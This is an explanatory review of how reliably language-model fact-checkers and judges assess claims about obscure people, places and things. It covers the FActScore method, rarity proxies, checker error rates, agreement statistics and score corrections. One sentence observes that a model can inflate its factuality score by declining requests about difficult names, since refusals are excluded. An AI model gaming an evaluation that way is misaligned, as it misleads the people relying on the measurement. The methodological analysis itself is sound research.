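# Reliability of LLM fact-checkers and judges on claims about rare entities

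## How automated fact-checkers work and how rarity is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and some of what it produces is false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations and publish hallucination rates so that people can compare models. Checking by hand is expensive, because even a short biography can contain 30 or 40 separate statements, so other language models now do most of it. Some are checkers, which label single statements as supported or not supported by evidence, and others are judges, which grade an answer, sometimes against an answer key.

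Many studies have found that models write less accurately about rare entities, meaning obscure people, places and things. Far fewer have measured whether fact-checkers are also less accurate on them. The two problems are easy to confuse. If a checker marks half the claims about a minor river as unsupported, the model that wrote them may have invented those claims, or the checker may have failed to verify true ones.

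### One biography in three steps

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the design that most checkers of long answers still follow. They asked models for short biographies, including one of Samuel Oboh, a little-known Canadian architect and manager, and checked the results against Wikipedia.

The model under test receives the request "Tell me a bio of Samuel Oboh" and returns a paragraph. A second model then splits each sentence into claims, also called atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, such as "Samuel Oboh is an architect". Splitting matters because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information, as 40% of sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. It also introduces some noise. Human experts who revised the machine's list of claims split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

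In the next step, retrieval, the program cuts Oboh's Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the five that best match the claim. It cannot search anything outside that page, including other Wikipedia articles that mention him.

To reach a verdict, the program prompts a language model with the passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?" If it can read the model's probabilities, it compares those for "True" and "False". Otherwise, it looks for one of the two words in the reply.

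The score for one answer y is its factual precision:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × (the number of claims in A that C supports)

Here A is the list of claims taken from the answer, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia. An answer with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, scores 0.7. The hallucination rate is one minus this score, or 30%. A model's overall score is the average over the requests it answered. Because refusals are excluded, a model can raise its score by declining requests about difficult names. The formula gives every claim the same weight, whether it concerns a birthplace or the reason someone is famous.

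The label "not supported" is awkward in this scheme because it covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that Wikipedia never mentions. Min and colleagues give the example of Hibo Wardere, who published a memoir called *Cut*. Google Books lists the memoir, but Wikipedia did not mention it, so a model that wrote about it lost credit for a true statement.

Treating a missing mention as an error is often reasonable for well-covered subjects. For example, one model listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. Neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other, which is decent evidence that the claim is wrong. The same rule is applied to rarer subjects, even though a missing mention is much weaker evidence when the subject's whole page is two paragraphs long.

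Later checkers split unsupported claims into "refuted" and "insufficient", the second meaning that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims. For GPT-5-mini, on a random sample of subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. The formula above gives a hallucination rate of 31.6%. Saeed and Razniewski also report a measure they call precision, which excludes insufficient claims from the denominator. By that measure 97.1% of the remaining claims are correct, and the hallucination rate is 2.9%. Both rates come from the same verdicts, so anyone comparing published rates needs to know how each one treats insufficient claims.

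The gap widens as subjects get more remote. The encyclopedia grew link by link from a single article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, and a companion paper on the public website, *LLMPEDIA* by Saeed and Razniewski (2026), reports the verdicts by distance from that article. One link away, 4.0% of claims were insufficient and 2.0% refuted. Six links away, 43.0% were insufficient and 1.0% refuted, while the share of subjects with a Wikipedia page had fallen from 100% to 51%. These labels cannot show whether the model asserts more falsehoods at greater depth, because an invented detail about a barely documented subject is also labeled "insufficient". *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not, although its abstract acknowledges that the evidence cannot separate rare knowledge from plausible hallucination.

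### What a grader can consult

Graders differ most in what they have to go on, and a rare entity deprives each kind of something different.

The simplest grader judges whether a claim is true from memory alone. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings or sharing a border. For example, the model OLMo2-13B accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul, who is less well known, has a sibling named Diego. Across four such relations, models were more likely to accept a fact when the more famous name came first. When both names were common in the training text, the order made no significant difference. Because all the test statements were true, the experiment shows that memory-based graders reject true claims about obscure subjects, but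 not whether they also accept false ones.

This also happens in working evaluations. *CREATE* (2026), a test of how inventively models connect ideas, used a language model to judge whether each link was factual. The judge marked a claim about the musician Rick McPhail as hallucinated, citing a lack of evidence that he existed as a musical artist. *CREATE* lists niche entities as a leading source of the judge's errors. A judge that relies on memory can also be wrong about familiar subjects. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge without search accepted the claim that the flag of Chad is a solid green rectangle, then changed its verdict when search results attributed the green flag to Libya.

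A grader with a fixed knowledge source, such as a copy of Wikipedia, depends less on memory, but a rare entity may have no page in that source, or only a very short one. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of rivers, natural disasters and car models. The team started with 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Only 40,914 had an English Wikipedia article, and only 17,783 had one that editors had not marked as a stub. The team excluded stubs and very short pages because there would have been nothing to check answers against. That was sensible, but it means that even a test of rare rivers leaves out most of them.

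Rare entities also tend to share names with other entities. Without the clarifying words in their titles, 3,293 river names in that collection are not unique, and English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. A checker can therefore retrieve plenty of evidence about the wrong river. Even the right page may lack the information needed to check a claim. In one RiDiC example, the claim that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength failed when the checker used only the storm's own page, but passed when it could also read other pages that link to it.

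Web search can find evidence that Wikipedia lacks. For *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected names that people had mentioned to chatbots. Because 52% of the names had no Wikipedia page, they used the top ten Google results for each name as evidence. In an example from Saeed and Razniewski, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims from a generated article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six open. A search of selected websites found support for five of those six.

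Searches for the most obscure subjects return little or nothing. Zhao and colleagues removed names with no usable pages from their data. Saeed and Razniewski, using strict rules about which sites count, found no usable web evidence for 28.2% of subjects outside Wikipedia. Their finding that 57.6% of claims about such subjects were supported therefore describes the better-documented ones.

A checker's instructions can also bias it against obscure claims. The prompt for the search-based checker in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tells the model to be skeptical of "highly specific or obscure claims" and not to guess. This guards against confirming fabricated claims, but it also makes obscurity a reason to withhold approval, so a true claim about a minor figure is held to a stricter standard than an equally well-sourced claim about a president.

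The last kind of grader has an answer key that somebody prepared in advance. This is probably the safest arrangement for a short question with one correct answer, but a key about a rare entity is harder to get right and harder to complete. Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles where Wikipedia had 156, and many more people could notice a mistake about Chicago than one about a little-known tributary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, excluded relations such as "has child" from their test questions because a model can name a different child from the one in the key and still be right.

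A judge can sometimes use its own knowledge to make up for a poor answer key, but not for people who barely appear in its training data. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise particular people and projects, and the rule for its judge is deliberately asymmetric. The judge may use anything it recalls to refute an answer, but must positively verify a specific fact to credit one. For people such as fellowship recipients and writers of minor papers, it credits only facts in the key or major, widely documented achievements, so other correct details get no credit.

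### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can go wrong in two directions, and Oboh's biography supplies a case of each.

A false acceptance is a false claim that the checker marks as supported. Human annotators found no support on Wikipedia for the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", and his page describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues report that a language model marked the claim as supported, both from memory and with retrieved passages in the prompt. They attribute this to a strong association between the name and the nationality.

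A false rejection is a true claim that the checker marks as not supported. In one variant of the verdict step, the checker turned the claim "Samuel Oboh is an architect" into the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and compared the answer, "Vice President", with "architect". Oboh held both positions, but the words did not match, so the checker rejected the claim.

Both mistakes occurred even though the evidence was available. With Hibo Wardere's memoir, by contrast, the checker applied its rule correctly, but the knowledge source was incomplete. Comparing the checker with human annotators won't reveal this kind of error if they read the same Wikipedia page. They will also label the memoir "not supported", and so agree with the checker even though the claim is true.

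### Measuring rarity

Studies of rare entities need to rank entities by popularity, meaning how much attention an entity gets or how much text there is about it. Researchers can't measure this directly for commercial models, whose training data are private, so they use proxies.

The most common measure of rarity is the number of views an entity's Wikipedia page receives. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly pageviews to estimate how often people discuss something on the web, partly because developers do not release the text their models were trained on. Braslavski and colleagues used pageviews to sort each class of entity into head, torso and tail, each accounting for a third of all views. Views are so concentrated that the head contains only 81 rivers, 0.2% of the total, while the tail includes the River Yare in England, which is not obscure. An entity in one study's tail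 can therefore be fairly prominent by another study's standards.

Corpus frequency more directly measures how often an entity appears in a model's training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer, and found that question-answering accuracy rises with this count. He et al. searched the open training corpus Dolma for every known name of each entity. About two-thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. Name matching also counts mentions of others with the same name, so an obscure person with a common name can look well known.

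The number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity is an easy-to-collect proxy for its rarity. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements and only the top 5% had 50 or more. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) set a separate cut-off for each category, such as artists, because some categories attract far more data entry than others. The number of statements partly reflects the habits of Wikidata's editors.

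Perplexity uses a language model itself as the instrument. It measures how surprising a name is, token by token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p over the n tokens of the name)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues computed it with the model Llama-3-8B, without any surrounding text, and treated high values as a sign of rarity. It works for names without a Wikipedia page, which pageviews cannot do. But it rates the string and not the bearer: a forgotten clerk called John Smith would pass for a familiar entity.

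Min and colleagues estimated how rare an entity is from the larger of two counts, its pageviews and its occurrences in Wikipedia, because either count alone can be too low when software links a name to the wrong article. They put people with a value under 100 in the lowest of five bands, "very rare".

The choice of measure matters because these measures rank entities differently. The table gives correlations from four studies, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared pageviews with exact counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to pretrain the open OLMo models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared pageviews with signals of familiarity taken from inside 22 models.

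| Measures compared | Entities | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese pageviews | Rivers | 0.62 | Braslavski and colleagues |
| English and Chinese pageviews | Natural disasters | 0.16 | Braslavski and colleagues |
| English and Chinese pageviews | Car models | 0.60 | Braslavski and colleagues |
| Pageviews and frequency in Wikipedia text | 35,868 entities | 0.335 | Zhang and colleagues |
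| Pageviews and frequency in training text | 2,000 entities of five types | 0.755 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Pageviews and frequency in training text | The 200 least frequent of each type | 0.101 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Pageviews and familiarity inside the model | Answer options in four question sets | 0.70 | Abdallah and colleagues |

The figure for disasters is the most striking of the first three. An earthquake or flood may draw heavy interest in one language and almost none in another, so "rare" often means rare among readers of English. Braslavski and colleagues conclude that the proxies are not interchangeable.

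Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities of each type and kept only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent. Removing the middle inflates the overall correlation of 0.755, because any measure that separates very common entities from very rare ones will produce a high correlation. The drop to 0.101 among rare entities is partly due to how little they vary in frequency. Even so, the correlation for the least frequent people was 0.003. Pageviews separate famous entities from obscure ones well enough, but they are close to useless for ranking the obscure ones, where the reliability of checkers is most in doubt. If a checker's accuracy looks flat across the rarest tiers, the checker may be equally accurate on all of them, or the tiers may not reflect real differences in rarity.

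Among the easily available measures of rarity, pageviews still work fairly well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on factual questions about entities such as universities, bridges and sports clubs. A model's recognition of an entity had a correlation of 0.774 with pageviews, compared with 0.502 for the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity. However, the pageview figure is based on only 78 questions.

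All these proxies measure how rare an entity is, but a checker judges individual claims about it. Many pages state a famous person's nationality, while perhaps only one names their first school. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of training passages containing both the subject and the answer tracked a model's accuracy better than the subject's pageviews did. A rare fact about a well-known person can therefore be as hard to check as a common fact about an obscure one, and a study that sorts claims only by entity will group rare facts with common ones.

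### Why the writer and the checker may fail together

A checker is useful when it makes mistakes on different claims from the writer. If both are language models, they may be wrong about the same claims, because they learned from much the same web text. If that text contains three sentences about a minor architect, both models learned from those three sentences, and both may fill the gaps with the same guess based on his name.

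Different language models share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer, which would favor using a checker from a different developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on data about which of two answers people prefer, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both tasks are quite different from checking claims about minor rivers, so these results make it plausible that a checker would share a model's errors on such claims, but they don't show how often this happens.

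Retrieval is supposed to keep the checker from repeating the writer's errors by giving it documents the writer did not have. But few people have written about rare entities, so both the training text and the documents available for retrieval are scarce. A falsehood that both models learned leads the checker to accept a false claim, whereas a page with little detail tends to make it reject a true one. A low score for rare entities can include both kinds of error, and their proportions can't be determined from the score alone.

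## How a checker's errors alter agreement figures and hallucination rates

A published hallucination rate combines the writing model's mistakes with the checker's. Let p be the model's true precision, the share of its claims that are true. Let r be the checker's false rejection rate, the share of true claims it rejects, and f its false acceptance rate, the share of false claims it accepts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 claims about famous people and 900 of them are true. The checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims, which leaves 855, and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones, which adds 20. It reports 875 supported claims, a precision of 0.875. In general, the observed precision q is

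q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

The published hallucination rate, 1 − q, would be 12.5% here, when the true rate is 10%.

Subtracting p from both sides gives the error in the score:

q − p = (1 − p)f − pr

The score is too high when false acceptances outnumber false rejections, and too low when the reverse is true. The balance depends on the model as well as the checker, because a more accurate model produces more true claims that can be wrongly rejected and fewer false ones that can be wrongly accepted. If p is the share of the model's claims that are true, r the share of true claims the checker rejects, and f the share of false claims it accepts, the errors cancel when p = f/(r + f). In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the example of a judge with r = 0.10 and f = 0.30, whose errors cancel when the model's accuracy is 0.75. This judge overstates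 the accuracy of every model below 0.75 and understates it for every model above.

Measured error rates can be even more lopsided. In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of language models with a reference text accepted all 300 true claims and 42 of 300 false ones, so r was 0 and f was 0.14. The false claims added details that the reference text did not mention, and a checker that only looks for contradictions accepts many such claims. A thin Wikipedia page can thus lead to false rejections if the checker requires support, or false acceptances if it only looks for contradictions. An earlier version of the paper reported a false acceptance rate of zero for the panel because a simulation had used the correct labels instead of the panel's verdicts.

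### The gap between famous and obscure entities

If r and f are the same for head and tail entities, subtracting one tier's formula from the other's gives

observed gap = (1 − r − f) × true gap

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Balanced Accuracy* for any two models graded by the same judge. The multiplier 1 − r − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. With r = 0.10 and f = 0.30, a true gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.24. A checker with the same error rates on common and rare entities will therefore understate how much worse models do on rare ones.

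If a checker's error rates differ between tiers, the observed gap can be too large or too small. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The strict checker often rejects true claims about obscure subjects, perhaps because it finds little about them. The lenient one accepts half of the false claims, perhaps because they sound plausible.

| Invented case | True precision | r | f | Observed precision | Published hallucination rate |
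|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| Tail, strict checker | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Tail, lenient checker | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 27.5% |

The true gap is 0.40 in both comparisons. The strict checker measures it as 0.425 and the lenient one as 0.15. Someone who read only the lenient checker's scores would conclude that the model is fairly accurate on obscure subjects, although half of what it writes about them is false.

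The strict checker gets 15% of its verdicts in the tail wrong, but its gap is nearly right because two errors happen to offset each other. If the head's error rates had applied in both tiers, the gap would have shrunk to 0.30. The change in error rates between tiers adds 0.125. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) splits the error in any judged comparison into these two parts, shrinkage and the difference in error rates. When the groups are close in true quality, there is little gap to shrink, so nearly all of the error comes from the difference in rates.

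A checker's errors can vary from one kind of material to another. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five automated checkers with human labels on 14 datasets of claims and source documents. For each of the two best checkers, accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims differed by more than 20 points on seven of the datasets. Some checkers overstated the error rate on one dataset and understated it on another. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo as a checker overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for summaries written by small models and by 0.8 points for those written by large models. Godbole and Jia did not sort claims by how rare their subjects were, so their results make a difference between common and rare entities plausible but don't show its direction.

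### Errors that cancel out

A checker can give exactly the right precision even when many of its verdicts on individual claims are wrong. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of true claims and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones (r = f = 0.20). If half of a model's claims are true, the two kinds of error cancel out and the observed precision is 0.50, which is correct, even though one verdict in five is wrong. If 90% of the claims are true, the same checker gives an observed precision of 0.74, so a hallucination rate of 10% is measured as 26%.

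An accurate total on one group of entities is therefore weak evidence that the total will be accurate on another. This limits what we can learn from an aggregate error rate, such as the difference between machine and human scores, which Min and colleagues use as one measure of their checker's quality.

A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the true labels 80% of the time can get the overall score wrong by as much as 20 points. For example, if half the claims are true, a checker that rejects 40% of the true ones and accepts no false ones will agree with human annotators on 80% of claims but report a precision of 0.30 instead of the true 0.50. The best models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them reliably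 would require more than 99% agreement for every model, without more information about the judge's errors.

### Why agreement changes when the checker does not

Studies usually report how often a checker and a human give the same label. This raw agreement depends on the mix of true and false claims:

agreement = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

A hypothetical checker rejects 10% of true claims (r = 0.10) and accepts 30% of false ones (f = 0.30) in both tiers. Its agreement with accurate human labels is 88% in the head, where 90% of claims are true, and 80% in the tail, where half are true. Agreement falls because the checker errs more often on false claims, which make up a larger share of the tail. If the two error rates were swapped, agreement would rise from 72% in the head to 80% in the tail.

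Cohen's kappa is meant to remove the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the head, the human labels 90% of claims as supported and the checker labels 84% that way. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "supported" 75.6% of the time and on "not supported" 1.6% of the time, so chance agreement is 77.2% and kappa is about 0.47. In the tail, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. The checker looks worse on rare entities by raw agreement and better by kappa, although it hasn't changed.

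Medical researchers have known for decades that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases get the same label. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine, in which two examiners decided whether dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but nearly all of those were passes, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes the same paradox and notes that it also appears when one evaluator strongly favors one label, as a very strict or very lenient checker would.

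Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of 1 − r and 1 − f. For the invented checker, it is 0.80 in both tiers. They also show that a worse judge can have higher ordinary accuracy. In a test set where 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Another caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because most responses were acceptable, but the first was better at distinguishing violations from acceptable responses, and therefore at measuring differences between models.

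But balanced accuracy can also hide whether a checker more often rejects supported claims or accepts unsupported ones. On a dataset of expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo recognized 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones. A smaller checker, Bespoke-7B, had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly reversed. For a hypothetical model with a true precision of 0.90, a checker with GPT-4-turbo's rates would give a precision of about 0.66, and one with those rates reversed would give about 0.51. A study of rare entities needs to report r and f separately for each tier, with the number of true and false claims used to calculate them.

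A clear difference in r between tiers doesn't prove that rarity caused it. Li distinguishes errors that depend on which system produced an answer from errors that depend on the task. Similarly, a checker's errors may depend on how rare the entity is or on what kind of claim is being checked. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims about dates and 20% of true claims about careers, however famous the person is. If the head's true claims are half dates and half careers, r is 11%. If the tail's are one-fifth dates and four-fifths careers, r is 16.4%. The checker does worse in the tail only because more of the claims there are about careers. Comparing claims of the same kind across tiers would reveal this.

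### Scores that require every claim to pass

Some benchmarks also report a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if the checker approves every claim in it. WildHallucinations is one of them. Small rates of false rejection then have large effects. If an answer has 27 claims, all true, and the checker's errors are independent of one another, the answer passes with probability

(1 − r)^27

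If the checker wrongly rejects 1.5% of true claims (an invented r of 0.015), a flawless answer has about a 0.67 chance of passing. With r = 0.04, the chance is about 0.33. If those were the rates for famous and obscure subjects, ordinary precision would fall only 2.5 points, from 98.5% to 96%, while the strict score would fall by half, even though the model made no mistakes in either tier. The effect is smaller for shorter answers. At r = 0.04, a flawless answer of ten claims would still pass about two times in three.

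Independence is a strong assumption for rare entities, because a checker that retrieves a namesake's page may reject every claim in an answer at once. If r were 0.04 only because the checker compared one answer in 25 with the wrong page, 96% of flawless answers would pass. Real errors probably fall between full independence and this complete clustering, so the formula can't convert a claim-level error rate into a strict score without some knowledge of how the errors cluster.

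False acceptances raise the strict score. An answer with one false claim and 26 true ones passes if the checker accepts the false claim and all the true ones, which happens with probability f(1 − r)^26, or about 0.20 at r = 0.015 and f = 0.30. Godbole and Jia measured the combined effect on a set of summaries. At worst, GPT-4-turbo understated the share of unsupported claims by 12.9 points and the share of summaries containing any unsupported claim by 29.8 points.

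### Correcting the score

If r and f are known, rearranging the first formula recovers the true precision:

p = (q − f) / (1 − r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the rapid test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that validated the test had included only 32 people without HIV, too few to estimate the test's false positive rate precisely. A study of famous entities can have a similar problem because it may contain very few false claims from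 which to estimate f.

Several recent papers apply the estimator to language models. Lee and colleagues use it with human-labeled examples and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in r and f as well as in the score. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, although the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compare the same formula with alternatives that also combine a few human labels with many machine verdicts.

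The correction works when the proportion of true claims changes, provided that r and f stay the same. Lee and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it is the one most in doubt for rare entities. In the invented example above, the strict checker reported 0.45 for the tail. Its own error rates there give the right answer:

(0.45 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.50

The head's error rates do not:

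(0.45 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.33

The raw score was off by 5 points, and the "corrected" score is off by 17. For the lenient checker, correcting with the head's rates changes 0.725 to 0.70, which barely helps. Li shows that, in general, borrowed error rates remove the shrinkage but divide the bias from the difference in rates by the first group's 1 − r − f. That value is below 1 for any imperfect checker, so the remaining bias grows.

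Li and Fiedler both observed this with real judges, though they compared different models rather than entities of different popularity. Li examined 20 pairs of coding agents, most of them successive versions, whose work could be checked by running software tests. Using the judge's error rates on the older version to correct the newer version's score raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Noise in the estimated rates could account for part of this increase, since the correction formula also magnifies noise.

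Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points ahead when scored against those answers, but 12.7 points behind when scored by the judge Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The correction formula divides by J, which is near zero when a judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so the corrected estimate is imprecise.

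Correcting tail results with the head's error rates sometimes gives an impossible value, which warns the reader that the rates don't fit. If only 10% of a hypothetical model's tail claims were true, the strict checker would report 0.17, and the correction would give a precision of −0.04. In the earlier example, however, the wrong answer was 0.33, which is plausible and so gives no warning. The only dependable remedy is to have people label claims in each tier.

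How a study chooses those claims also affects the result. People must review claims the checker accepted as well as those it rejected, or they will miss false acceptances. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers about heart disease. Experts examined 100 claims for missed errors, and 11 of them came from a small group that a second judge had disputed. That group made up only 11 of every 300 claims overall, so treating the 100 as a simple random sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold. The paper therefore weights each group by its true share. A study that labels equal numbers of head and tail claims must also weight them by their true shares before it publishes an overall figure.

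The correction can't fix errors caused by gaps in the knowledge source. If the annotators read only the Wikipedia page the checker used, true claims like the one about Hibo Wardere's memoir still count against the model. To estimate the share of claims that are true, the annotators would have to search more widely than the checker did.

### How many human labels a checker can save

If every tier needs its own human labels, the checker's practical value lies in reducing how many. The Rogan–Gladen formula isn't the most economical way to use them. Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the human verdicts on a random sample and adjusts their average using the checker's verdicts on everything:

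estimate = h + λ(c_all − c_sample)

Here h is the share of sampled claims that humans marked as true, c_sample is the share of the same claims that the checker approved, and c_all is the share of all claims that it approved. If the sample happens to contain an unusually large share of claims that the checker approves, the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ is larger when the checker's verdicts correlate strongly with the human ones.

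Suppose half of a hypothetical model's tail claims are true, the checker has r = 0.10 and f = 0.30, and people label 200 claims at random. Estimating precision from the human labels alone gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Using the same labels to estimate r and f, then correcting an unlimited number of checker verdicts with the Rogan–Gladen formula, gives a wider margin of about 9 points. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ reduces the margin to about 5.5 points.

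Dorner and colleagues prove that even unlimited checker verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. They also show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the checker is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a checker can at best halve the number of human labels required.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

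- The true labels and the judge's verdicts each have only two values, such as supported and not supported.
- The labeled items are a uniform random sample, and the items are independent of one another. Claims from the same biography are often not independent.
- The estimation method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and it uses only the verdicts, without modeling how they depend on the content of each item.
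- The judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model's true score.

For a fact-checker, the last condition has a simple interpretation. Agreement is no higher than the model's precision exactly when at least half of the claims the checker rejects are actually true. The limit follows from this, because ρ² can be written as a product:

ρ² = (1 − r − f) × (share of approved claims that are true + share of rejected claims that are false − 1)

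For a checker that does better than guessing, the first factor is at most 1. The share of approved claims that are true is also at most 1, and at most half of the rejected claims are false, so the product cannot exceed one half.

The invented checker with r = 0.10 and f = 0.30 meets the condition in the head, where its agreement of 0.88 is below the model's precision of 0.90. Out of 1,000 claims it rejects 160, of which 90 are true. ρ² in the head is 0.24, so 100 human labels are as useful as about 132 without the checker. In the tail, agreement is 0.80 and precision only 0.50, so the limit of two does not apply. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version for models with a score of at least 0.5. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, for ε between 0 and 1, the limit is 2/ε. The tail checker makes 0.4 times as many mistakes as the model, which would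 allow a factor of up to five, but the actual factor is 1.6.

A checker can therefore save more human labels on obscure subjects than on famous ones, because the model makes more mistakes there that the checker can catch. That advantage shrinks if the checker becomes too lenient. With the lenient tail rates from the earlier table, the checker's ρ² is 0.25, and 100 human labels with the checker are only as informative as 134 without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations made a set of human labels about 1.5 times as informative.

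In experiments, the savings are usually modest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors below two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. They also checked each subject separately, because a judge that is weaker than a model overall might be stronger in some subjects. When Claude graded GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena. For the same number of human labels, the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than correcting any judge's verdicts with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

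## The FActScore study of biographies, checked by people and by machine

To measure a checker's errors on obscure subjects, researchers need human-labeled claims about subjects at every level of popularity. Min and colleagues collected such labels in 2023, and others still use them to test new checkers. Newer models have replaced the three systems they studied, so those systems' scores are mainly of historical interest. The checker's accuracy figures matter more because later work relies on them. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), for instance, labeled its biographies automatically on the grounds that the method is "a very good proxy for human annotation".

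### How people labeled the claims

The study covers 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues sorted candidates into five popularity bands and four regions of citizenship, then sampled evenly from the 20 groups, which gives about 37 people per band. They measured popularity as the larger of a person's pageviews and Wikipedia mentions, with cutoffs between bands at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

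The study used biographies written by InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model), ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. Excluding refusals, the systems wrote 505 biographies, averaging 26 claims each for InstructGPT, 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for PerplexityAI.

Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour, gave each a two-hour qualification test, and assigned the labeling only to those with fact-checking experience. Labeling all three biographies of one person took about 25 minutes. The whole job took 76 hours and cost about $2,000.

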